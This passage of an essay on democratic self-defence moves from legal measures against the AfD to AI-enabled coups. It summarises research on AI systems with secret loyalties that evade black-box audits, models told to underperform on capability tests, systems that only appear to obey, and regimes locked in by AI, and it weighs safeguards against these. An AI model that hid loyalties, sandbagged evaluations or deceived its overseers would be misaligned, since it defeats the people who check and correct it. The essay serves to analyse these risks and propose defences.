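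A local ban could stop a party from taking over a town without depriving its supporters of a vote in national elections. It could also come much earlier than a national ban, because a party may dominate one council while it has 1% of the national vote. But local measures depend on the national government's support. Before 1933, some southern German states banned political uniforms on their own, and the national government overruled them. Local politicians are also closer to their rivals than national judges are, so they may more easily mistake a personal enemy for a threat to democracy.

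#### Disqualifying individuals

Under Article 18 of Germany's Basic Law, the Federal Constitutional Court can strip people of freedoms such as speech and assembly if they abuse them to fight the democratic order. It may also bar them from voting and standing for office while the forfeiture lasts. A single state government can apply for forfeiture, so supporters of the measure would not need a majority in the Bundesrat. The court would examine one person's conduct rather than the character of a whole party, and voters could still choose the party's other candidates.

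All four earlier attempts failed, so nobody knows how the court would apply the article to a prominent politician today. A successful case would achieve little if the party had other capable leaders, but it could matter if one person holds the factions together or is about to become an interior minister.

Some disqualifications happen without a prior court judgment. In 2025 the electoral committee in the city of Ludwigshafen kept an AfD politician off the ballot for mayor because it doubted his loyalty to the constitution, which state law requires of mayors. This was quick, but it gave other politicians a large part in the decision, and the courts declined to intervene before the election. If courts later rule that a committee was wrong, the city can repeat the vote, but the candidate has still missed the campaign voters were following.

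#### Protecting courts and police in advance

Parliament can pass measures that limit every future government without anyone having to prove what the AfD wants. In December 2024 the federal parliament wrote the number of constitutional judges, their twelve-year terms and other basic rules about the court into the Basic Law. A government with an ordinary majority can no longer add judges to outvote the existing ones. Two months later the AfD doubled its share of the vote, and it could have blocked the amendment if it had held a third of the seats.

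The protection is incomplete because Parliament left the two-thirds majority required to elect judges in an ordinary law, which a simple majority can change. It did so partly because the same requirement could let a hostile minority block new judges. The amendment lets the other chamber fill a vacancy in some deadlocks.

The interior ministers have also prepared for a colleague from the AfD. Their conference used to require unanimity but can now act if 13 of the 16 state ministers agree. The Bundestag has passed a bill that would let the intelligence services restrict cooperation with a state if there are factual indications that sharing information would seriously damage overriding security interests. According to *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum*, Dobrindt said he wanted majority decisions both because of the AfD and because a future minister from Berlin,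 where the Left was negotiating to join the government, might obstruct the conference.

That remark points to a danger of rules that apply to everyone. A federal government could also use them against a loyal opposition party that governs a state. The 13-vote rule carries little risk of this, since it only prevents a veto. The power to withhold intelligence is easier to misuse, and a court should be able to check the government's reasons for using it.

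#### Changing the electoral system

Kouroutakis proposes "strategic democracy" as an alternative to militant democracy. He would address voters' demand for anti-democratic parties by choosing an electoral system in which parties with "more enemies than supporters" win little power. Rhein's proposal is closer to addressing that demand through policies on jobs or housing.

A two-round election is a simple example. Suppose the imagined party has 15% of the vote in every district and most other voters would support almost anyone against it. Under proportional representation, it wins 15 of 100 seats. If each district instead elects one member, with a runoff between the top two candidates, it may win none. Its supporters keep their votes and their party, and no judge has to decide what its leaders secretly want. But the rule would also exclude many small democratic parties, so their voters would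 lose representation to guard against a party they may dislike as much as anyone does.

Once a party is as large as the AfD in Saxony-Anhalt, this protection may fail. The CDU, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left together won about 43.8%, almost exactly the AfD's share. Even if all their supporters united behind one candidate in a statewide second round, the outcome would depend on the remaining voters. If each district had a single round instead, the AfD could win most seats because its opponents would divide their votes.

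Germany's existing rules nearly had a similar effect. A party normally needs 5% of the vote to enter a state parliament, which keeps out small parties, including extremist ones. The BSW won 5.3%. According to Infokava, if it had fallen below 5%, the AfD would have had an absolute majority of the seats with a minority of the votes. So a country should choose such a system well before a hostile party becomes large. If the other parties rewrite the electoral law when that party is about to win, this will look much like what Fidesz did in Hungary, and may accidentally help the party.

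### Do gradual steps only warn the party?

A state that begins with mild measures warns the movement that harsher ones may follow. Its leaders can then hide their aims, move money, train replacements and present each measure as proof that the establishment is persecuting them. If the measures fail, they may have made a later ban harder to enforce.

In November 2026 Weidel said that she "definitely" expected an application to ban the AfD in 2027 and that the party was preparing for it, as reported in finanzen.at's *Weidel rechnet 2027 mit AfD-Verbotsantrag* (2026). She also said that the new law on the intelligence services would create the conditions for a ban, although much of the law concerns espionage, terrorism and sabotage. The party has therefore had plenty of warning from the public debate alone, and its leaders can present even a general security law as a grievance. A government that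 avoided every step the AfD might complain about could hardly act at all.

Repeated measures also give the party more chances to win in court. If officials impose four measures, and each has an independent 70% chance of surviving a legal challenge, the chance that all four survive is 24%. The party needs only one victory to claim that the state has treated it unfairly, and it won such a victory in Cologne. Officials therefore do better with a few well-prepared measures than with many hasty ones.

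Greece offers some evidence that mild measures can work slowly. Its constitution does not expressly allow the state to dissolve a party, so from 2013 the state used prosecutions and funding cuts against Golden Dawn, a violent neo-Nazi party. Kouroutakis reports that the party still rose from about 7% of the vote in 2012 to 9% in the 2014 European election, and became the third-largest force in parliament in 2015. But it lost all its seats in 2019, and in 2020 a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. The economy had also begun to recover by then, so the measures may explain only part of the party's decline.

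Greece could wait because Golden Dawn never came close to governing, and prosecutors could use the ordinary criminal law because the party's members had committed serious violence. Officials have less time and fewer crimes to prosecute when a party mostly obeys the law and has 43.8% of the vote in one state.

Advance warning weakens some measures more than others. Observation is less effective once the party knows about it, and so is a ban if the party has had years to build a successor. A rule that stops one minister from blocking the work of the interior ministers' conference works just as well when everyone knows about it, and the AfD cannot avoid it by hiding its aims. Such rules also give the party's voters less cause for grievance than a ban does, because their votes still count and their party can still govern. The rules would not stop an AfD government from harming people by lawful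 means, but they could leave other officials able to respond if it began to break the law.

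## How could AI make a seizure of power quick and permanent?

Even a party that controls the interior ministry needs police officers who will carry out its orders. Hitler's government found enough of them, but some attempts to seize power have failed for lack of cooperation. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, and a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, declared himself chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, workers held a general strike, and he gave up within five days. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could do the work of people who refuse to help.

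*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument most fully. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power illegitimately, relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. The report assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It described this as far beyond the AI of April 2025, but said many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

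### Why plotters have needed so many people

Davidson describes two kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use part of the army to remove the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on his power, as happened gradually in Venezuela. Established democracies have been fairly safe from military coups, but less so from executive ones.

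Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups succeed. Soldiers do not want to fight their own army, so most join the side they expect to win. Suppose an army has 100 battalions and ten of them support a coup. The coup fails if the other 90 expect each other to resist, but if they expect each other to give way, they all do, even if every one of them preferred the old government. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and public buildings, announce that the army is behind them, and hope that nobody contradicts them.

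A tenth of an army may be enough, but only if those soldiers are willing and the rest stay passive. Davidson thinks this would be very hard to arrange in the United States, where soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be too. In Finland in 1932, the Lapua uprising failed partly because the chief of staff resisted pressure from within the army.

New rulers also need people's cooperation after the coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. Officials can also refuse orders, though a single refusal may not be enough. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered that the prosecutor investigating him be fired. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the resignations alerted the country, and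 Nixon left office less than a year later.

### AI workers that obey one leader

A leader could avoid such refusals by replacing people with AI systems that obey him. Forethought calls this singular loyalty. Heads of state, senior officers and the heads of AI companies are best placed to do this. They might do it without planning a coup, perhaps because a president wants his policies carried out faster or a chief executive wants engineers who don't argue.

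In one of the report's examples, a country buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. The robots will then carry out illegal orders in some situations, including orders that help the head of state stay in power.

Writing a better rule is surprisingly hard. If the robots must refuse illegal orders, they need a way to judge what is legal, even when the president and parliament disagree. If they always defer to a court or committee, its members could use the robots to stage a coup. Human soldiers face the same problem, but thousands of them make separate judgments, and they would probably ignore a court that claimed the powers of parliament and government.

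Outsiders would see much of this beforehand, in contracts, arguments about whose orders come first, and perhaps resignations. But the signs would be ambiguous, because commanders have always expected obedience. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

Replacing people on this scale would probably take a long time. *AI Integrity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that over 60% of US federal employees now use AI daily, but an employee who uses AI can still refuse an order. Armed forces have good reason to move slowly, since a robot that misreads a situation may kill their own soldiers. According to Forethought, military AI in 2025 was designed to follow instructions, and its human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal. Robots also have to improve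 a great deal before they can match people at physical work, and somebody has to build, transport and repair them.

Davidson and his colleagues expect some of this caution to disappear in a war or an arms race. They also point out that a coup would not require a fully automated army. If, in a constitutional crisis, 10% of the robots obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing, he would already have the lack of resistance that Singh's plotters try to achieve with a radio announcement.

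### Loyalties that nobody can see

Someone could also build an AI system that appears to serve the government or the army but really serves one person. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has intentionally oriented it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a company, a state or an executive.

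Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely to attempt a seizure of power, though officials, senior employees and foreign governments might also try. A chief executive whose AI engineers obey only him could tell them to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Those systems would help design their successors and could pass the loyalty on until it reached military systems. An army that tested the systems before buying them might be years too late to prevent this, and might not detect the loyalty, because the designers could have prepared the systems to pass its tests.

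In April 2025 Davidson and his colleagues thought this would be very difficult. Researchers had trained AI systems to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. But *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Auditors can miss these loyalties if they test a model only by asking it questions and reading its answers.

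The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of interest* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in an AI model and asked several teams to find it. Teams succeeded only if they could examine the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors work under the same restriction. In the earlier model of warning signs, these auditors' hit rate may be close to zero.

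The 2026 paper also mentions a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is evidence that a model can favour one person in ordinary use. But people noticed it, and giving someone's opinions too much weight is very different from helping them overthrow a government.

A plotter would also struggle to make the system reliable. A secret loyalty that affects behaviour only after a rare signal is less likely to be found by auditors, but it may be too inflexible for the confusion of a real coup. A loyalty that operates all the time is more useful to the plotter but gives auditors more chances to notice it. The plotter cannot rehearse the coup in realistic conditions, so a system that has passed every private test may still behave differently during the coup itself. *Secretly loyal AIs* treats secret loyalties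 as one of the most plausible paths to an AI-enabled coup, but calls the problem "very tractable" if developers adopt the known countermeasures.

### Capabilities that only a few people can use

Singular and secret loyalties are most dangerous once governments and armies rely on AI. But a group might be able to seize power sooner if its AI were far better than anyone else's at military research, hacking or political strategy. It could develop weapons without employees who might report it, or use the AI's advice to win an otherwise traditional struggle with courts and parliament. It might also take control of any automated weapons already in service.

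If everyone had equally good AI, rival groups could keep each other in check, but Forethought expects access to narrow. Fewer companies may be able to afford the most advanced systems, and a government might merge their projects for security reasons. Inside each company, managers will probably restrict access to dangerous capabilities, while AI takes over the work of the researchers who now need that access. The chief executive or the head of state could still demand full access.

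Outsiders would see only part of this. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it when the report appeared in April 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether a long delay means that a company is testing a model carefully or that its leaders are keeping the best version to themselves. If the model is secretly loyal to those leaders, they could even instruct it to do badly on tests of its capabilities.

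Competition is a good reason to doubt that one group will get so far ahead. Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge that four groups appear on a list of the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has also been falling by about two-thirds a year, so poorer groups can often copy the leaders' results a year or two later. But by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a prominent test of scientific knowledge. And competitors can restrain a leader only if they know roughly what it can do.

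The three dangers could reinforce each other. In a fictional example from the report, the head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He later fears what the Pentagon will do with his technology, and orders those systems to make all their successors secretly loyal to him. Eventually military robots surround the White House on his orders. The first step, replacing his staff, is the easiest to see. But at that point he has no plan for a coup and may have broken no law, so officials who wanted to stop him would face the same difficulty as they would with a party that has 1% of the vote.

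### How fast could one group pull ahead?

A one-year lead may be harmless if a year's progress is modest. It matters much more if AI takes over AI research, because each improvement could then help produce the next. The AI systems doing the research would also be numerous and fast. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and works 24 hours a day instead of eight does 30 working days of thinking in one day.

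Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A group that fully automated its research four months before its competitors could have an advantage like the one ChatGPT had over GPT-2, a much weaker model released about three years earlier. Hitler's rise and the NPD case both took years, and voters and courts would not normally have time to correct a mistake made over four months.

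The estimate is a forecast, and even on Davidson's own figures such a jump is less likely than not. Software alone is also not enough for most kinds of coup. A group that designs better robots still needs factories and materials to build thousands of them, and other people may notice the factories. Taking over existing weapons would avoid the delay of building robots, but only in a country that had already automated much of its army.

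By late 2026 the leading laboratories had automated much of their programming, but not all of their research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The September figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

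These are the companies' own claims, and there is evidence that people remain essential. OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities, and Help Net Security (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

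Automating one part of a project may speed up the whole by less than one would expect. If programming takes half the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. This may be why general progress in AI has stayed fairly steady. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. But the remaining human work could shrink quickly, as the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. Officials who waited for the index to jump might learn about full automation only after the leading group had begun to benefit from it.

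### Could such a regime last?

Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died and his successor wanted something else, because soldiers and officials changed sides, because the population rebelled, or because another country invaded. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Finnveden wrote with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove most of these possibilities. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The argument has three steps:

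1. A regime could preserve its goals exactly. Computers can store many copies of the same information and correct a damaged copy by comparing it with the others. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance that at least two are damaged is only about 0.03%. With more copies it soon becomes negligible.
2. It could have those goals carried out by AI systems that do not age, retire or want power for themselves. If some of them began to behave differently, the regime could restart them from an original version, or ask many slightly different versions for a decision and follow the majority.
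3. It could prevent anyone from overthrowing it. With enough loyal AI, a regime could cheaply watch everyone who might build dangerous weapons or a rival institution.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years. They call such an outcome lock-in, meaning that some event has made an important feature of the long-term future much less uncertain. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say little about how likely it is. A ruler could first secure his regime for a few decades and use that time to secure it for centuries, so he would not have to decide on lock-in at the start.

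Their second step is the weakest, as they partly admit. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI a chosen set of goals, and they have no argument that rules out every way those goals might later change. A ruler who misjudged his AI systems might lose power to them. Forethought's report on coups discusses such a case, in which a leader seizes power with systems that only appear to obey him.

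The third step depends on an institution that nobody else can challenge, and the longest estimates assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Someone who seized a single country would still face the others. Hitler's promised thousand-year empire ended after twelve years because he lost a war. Davidson and his colleagues reply that very fast AI progress might let one country dominate the rest, but then the case for permanence also depends on the uncertain forecast about speed.

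AI would probably do more to keep rulers in power by replacing their supporters than by extending the rulers' lives. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. A ruler with AI soldiers and officials would no longer depend on people who might change sides, and a strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

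Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that it is speculative. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later defended the idea in much more detail, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years. A much shorter lock-in would still affect the choice of when to act. Polish and Hungarian voters eventually removed governments that had entrenched themselves. If a new regime could prevent this for a century, the people who could have stopped it would not live to see the mistake corrected.

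Speed makes late action less likely to work, and permanence makes the loss larger. The table starts from the earlier example with a 2% chance of takeover. The second column reduces the chance that late action works from 50% to 10%. The third also makes the loss ten times as large.

| Policy | Original example | Fast takeover | Fast and lasting takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6 |
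| Never act | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Wait for the sign | 1.66 | 2.30 | 18.86 |

If a takeover is fast, waiting for a warning sign is no longer worthwhile, because the sign comes too late to be much use. But against a threat this unlikely, acting now still has a worse expected outcome than doing nothing. Acting now becomes the best policy only when the takeover would also last.

The 2% figure is made up, and nobody has a good way to replace it. Medzihorsky and Lindberg could test their warning sign on past elections, but nobody has ever carried out an AI-enabled coup, so no record exists for estimating how often people would attempt one or succeed. As with party bans, the risk of a very large loss also has to be counted on both sides of the comparison. A government that took control of all advanced AI to prevent a coup would give a few of its officials the kind of exclusive access that could make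 one possible.

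## When, and against whom, should anyone act to prevent an AI-enabled seizure of power?

The German court refused to ban the NPD because the party had hostile aims but no realistic chance of achieving them. With a president or the head of an AI company, officials may instead be able to see that he has the means to take power but not whether he wants to.

### The German test without a party programme

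Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company secretly wants to take over the government. A judge applying the 2017 test would start with the executive's aims. A party's aims are usually easy to establish because it has to tell voters what it wants. The executive doesn't need voters, and he hardly needs human supporters either if his AI systems can do their work, so he has no reason to tell anyone his aims.

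The judge would then look for systematic preparation. The chief executive trains better models, sells them to the army and replaces his engineers with AI, but his competitors do the same for commercial reasons. Building a secret loyalty into a model would give him away, but he would take care to hide it.

Potentiality, the condition the NPD failed to meet, would be the easiest to prove. Outsiders can estimate a company's computing power and read about its government contracts. Once AI could replace soldiers and officials, a leading company's position might be enough to make a seizure of power possible.

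The test works even less well for a head of state, who commands the army from the first day in office. If he demands that government AI follow his instructions, he may be planning never to leave office, or he may be tired of officials who ignore him. In Germany, the federal government is one of only three bodies that can apply for a party ban, so a similar procedure against the government's own leader would need a different applicant.

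In 1956 the German court in effect presumed that a party was dangerous because of its aims. It would be worse to presume that anyone with the means to seize power intends to do so, since that would treat every president and every large AI company as an enemy of democracy.

### Does capacity alone justify a restriction?

Many charities require two signatures on a large cheque. Adopting this rule does not imply that the treasurer is a thief, and it would be odd to wait for evidence against her first. Democracies treat their leaders in much the same way. Parliaments control budgets, courts can overturn decisions, and many constitutions limit a president's terms, however honest the president is.

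However, the capacity to seize power justifies only some kinds of restriction. If someone has enough power to overthrow a government, that is a good reason to make them share control of that power and let others inspect how they use it, but a poor reason to remove them from office or close their company. They have done nothing wrong, and somebody else would soon have the same power.

IAPS argues that executives of AI companies deserve particular scrutiny, because a sudden jump in capabilities may put them under unprecedented temptation or pressure to subvert their own systems. It cites Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as warnings about unaccountable power. Those cases show that companies can deceive outsiders for years, though none involved an attempt to overthrow a government.

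Forethought's report applies the same reasoning to drone factories. If a factory could quickly and discreetly switch from general-purpose drones to autonomous weapons, the report recommends overseeing it based on what it could produce, whatever its owners intend.

Legislators usually measure capacity by size. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would set a developer's duties partly by its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others.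 It would therefore not cover a company that kept its best model for itself, although exclusive access is one of the main dangers. It would also not cover an army that trained no models but commanded thousands of robots.

### Rules for everyone in power

Party bans are hard to justify early because they take political rights from particular people based on a forecast. Most early measures against an AI-enabled coup can instead apply to everyone in a given position. If every leading developer has to admit auditors, no one has to decide which chief executive is dangerous or penalize anyone for an opinion.

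In the earlier example of a fast takeover with a 2% chance of happening, acting now had an expected harm of 4.2, compared with 2 for doing nothing, because restricting a movement itself did 4 units of harm. Suppose a general rule does only 1 unit of harm and works just as often. Acting now then has an expected harm of 1.2 and is the best policy, even though the takeover is no more likely. But if the rule works only half the time, the expected harm is 2, the same as for doing nothing. A rule that companies can easily evade may therefore be pointless, even if it does little harm.

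General rules also produce evidence about people's aims. Before a rule requires audits, a chief executive who keeps outsiders away from his training data is behaving like most of his competitors. Once the rule exists, he can keep them away only by breaking it or persuading others to abolish it, and either will attract attention. Officials who want to restrict him can then point to something he did instead of guessing at his aims.

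Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some people will try only if they get an easy opportunity, which safeguards can prevent. It also expects powerful people to support protections while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That is a reason to agree on the rules before any company gains a large lead, since that company would then have much less to fear from its rivals.

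### How early each safeguard must work

Forethought says all its proposed safeguards should be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. But they work in different ways, so some have to be ready much earlier than others.

| Safeguard | Latest useful moment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses to help insert secret loyalties | Before AI does most AI research | It may refuse legitimate research |
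| Audits for secret loyalties | Before a model helps design its successor | Auditors see trade secrets |
| A digital fingerprint of each model | Immediately after training | It cannot reveal a loyalty added during training |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Before the army depends on one | Higher costs |
| Divided command over military robots | Before the army deploys them in large numbers | Slower orders in a war |
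| Repair of critical systems with the help of AI | Before many people can use AI to attack them | A few people have the capability first |
| Shared access to AI that plans strategy | When the leading group starts to use it | Others may misuse it |
| Limits on partisan use of government AI | Before AI replaces many officials | Disputes over what counts as partisan |

Audits are among the most urgent measures because a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build. If auditors find the loyalty in the first model, the company can retrain it, but three generations later they would have to suspect every system that model helped build, perhaps including their own audit tools. Auditors also need access to the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that examining this data revealed planted loyalties much more reliably than questioning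 the model did.

Fingerprinting the model takes less effort. As soon as training ends, the company calculates a short string of characters from the model's weights and stores it in several safe places. If somebody later changes the weights, a newly calculated string won't match the stored one. To make tampering harder during training, Forethought recommends having several people review the code and giving different teams control of different stages. It wants human teams to keep these roles even after AI could do all the work.

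Having several suppliers helps only if they are independent. An army might buy robots from three manufacturers that all use AI from the same company, which could subvert all the robots. Even if the suppliers are independent, one of the three could subvert its own robots and give a plotter control of a third of the force. In Singh's account of coups, a tenth can be enough if the rest stays passive, so the army also has to decide in advance who may order the other robots to resist.

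Forethought suggests two ways to divide command. Small groups of robots could answer to different officers, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large force could act together, but only after several people approved its orders, with a court able to veto unlawful ones. More tentatively, Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that every system should have a simple remote off-switch. The off-switch would need to be secured as carefully as the robots, because a plotter who controlled it could turn off the robots loyal to the constitution.

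How widely access is shared has to depend on the capability. Forethought proposes making AI for strategy and political analysis public where possible, so that a president's opponents could get advice as good as his. It would give hacking capabilities first to people who protect critical systems. It would keep military research restricted, with several government bodies supervising it.

### What the safeguards cost

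The most obvious drawback of safeguards is that they slow development. If two companies would each need ten months to automate their research, and safeguards add 10% to one company's time, that company finishes a month after the other, which could matter a great deal if progress then speeds up. Rules that bind all the leading companies in one country keep safeguards from putting any of them behind the others, but companies abroad could still gain an advantage. Forethought therefore recommends research into safeguards that hardly reduce productivity, partly because a leader would find it harder to justify removing them.

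Some restrictions are also hard to write. An engineer who removes a model's safeguards may be preparing a coup or testing how dangerous the model is. Forethought proposes allowing such work by default but logging it and checking it against the person's official duties, or requiring several people to approve it. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals.

Inspection also puts secrets at risk. An auditor with access to the weights, data and code could sell them or be bribed by a foreign government to hand them over. The report suggests giving sensitive information only to trusted bodies and publishing redacted versions. If a company refuses full access to outsiders, its own staff could do the deeper checks, but they work for the people most likely to attempt a coup.

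The people who enforce the safeguards may also gain too much power. A government could try to prevent a race between companies by merging their projects into one. This might improve security and leave more time for safety work, but Forethought points out that no independent project would then understand the technology well enough to check for secret loyalties. The government and the army would also depend on a single supplier. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, but warns that trusting them blindly could put that control in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

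Leaving the job to companies has a similar drawback. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objects that managed development could let the few firms that build frontier models define the dangers and write the rules meant to restrain them. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs one of those firms, OpenAI, has said it would be "very, very bad" if a single company or government controlled AI. The article adds that OpenAI keeps its models closed, so outsiders can't inspect how they work.

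### Who decides when the state is the suspect?

Several American proposals for stopping dangerous AI would give the power to officials who answer to the president. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Another bill would have the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, review powerful models before their release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that release would generally depend on following its recommendations.

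These powers could help against a dangerous company chief executive, but if the danger came from the president, the people using them would work for him. He could shut down every advanced system except those that obeyed him, and his intelligence agency would see his opponents' best tools before they did. The government has already shown that it can act quickly. Export controls cut off access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Nothing suggests that this was part of an attempt to seize power, but a president attempting one could use similar tools.

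Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would make such a power harder to abuse. Commerce officials could halt a model only if they persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless they proved their case again. These conditions closely resemble the limits Ashworth and Zedner proposed for preventive measures.

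Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI and other global problems, thinks the draft goes too far. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he summarises the proposal as "one agency, one court, and only once the threat is imminent", and says it is unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent. The proposal also shares a weakness with the German rules on party bans, because if the Commerce Secretary is loyal to a president who wants a dangerous system to keep running, nobody else can apply to the court.

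Wiblin's remedy is to let state attorneys general petition the same court. That seems sensible, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary but not a state attorney general, and some attorneys general will normally belong to the opposition. He also argues that the most dangerous arrangement would put AI companies under the people who already control the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law, but Wiblin says it has not offered to let states halt a model.

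Legislatures can act as a check too. In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats have promised wide-ranging investigations of AI companies and the companies' ties to the White House. But a democracy can't rely on the president's opponents winning at the right time. Forethought therefore proposes giving information about AI capabilities and use to representatives of all major parties.

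A company could also restrain the state. Its contract with an army might forbid certain uses of its technology, and the government could not change those terms alone. But nobody elected the company, and a broad veto would let its executives overrule a legitimate government. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe a growing fusion of public authority and private technology, which makes it harder to treat either as an independent check on the other. A short list of prohibited uses, agreed before the contract starts and enforceable in court, would be easier to defend than a general right to refuse.

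No single body can be trusted to act in every case. Several independent bodies should be able to start an inspection on weak evidence, because a needless inspection does little harm. A shutdown should require strong evidence and a court's approval, because it can do serious harm and is an obvious tool for someone plotting to seize power.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a more general version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A town can easily change a road plan before anyone builds the houses, for example, but residents may discover the traffic problem only after they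 move in.

Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily correct if they prove mistaken. Using several AI suppliers, dividing command and building in off-switches fit that advice well. But in his dilemma, technology becomes hard to change mostly because people have adapted to it. A coup plotter would deliberately make it hard to change and would also hide the evidence, so the dilemma may understate the case for acting early against a coup.

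The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred independent experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. The dilemma resembles the choice about party bans, but acting too early on AI mainly risks bad policy rather than injustice to particular people.

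A government can learn something before anyone attempts a coup. The experts note in their report that evidence about future risks comes partly from laboratory studies and modelling, and experiments with secret loyalties are an example. Such experiments can show whether audits work, but they provide very little evidence about how many executives or presidents would try to seize power. The report's chapters on risk cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy, but none covers a seizure of power by the people who run AI projects or governments.

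### Triggers fixed in advance

One way to ease both dilemmas is to decide early but act later, using triggers. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that requires a stated measure once it is met. The measure burdens nobody until then, and leaders have less room to argue at the last minute that the danger is not serious yet. But this works only if somebody reliable checks the condition and the people the measure restricts can't cancel it.

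AI companies already have something similar. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. They can affect what a company does. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking and that only a small group of testers would get access to its full capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Earlier that year, Anthropic had delayed the wide release of its Mythos model so that it could first help find weaknesses in critical systems (Noahpinion, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*).

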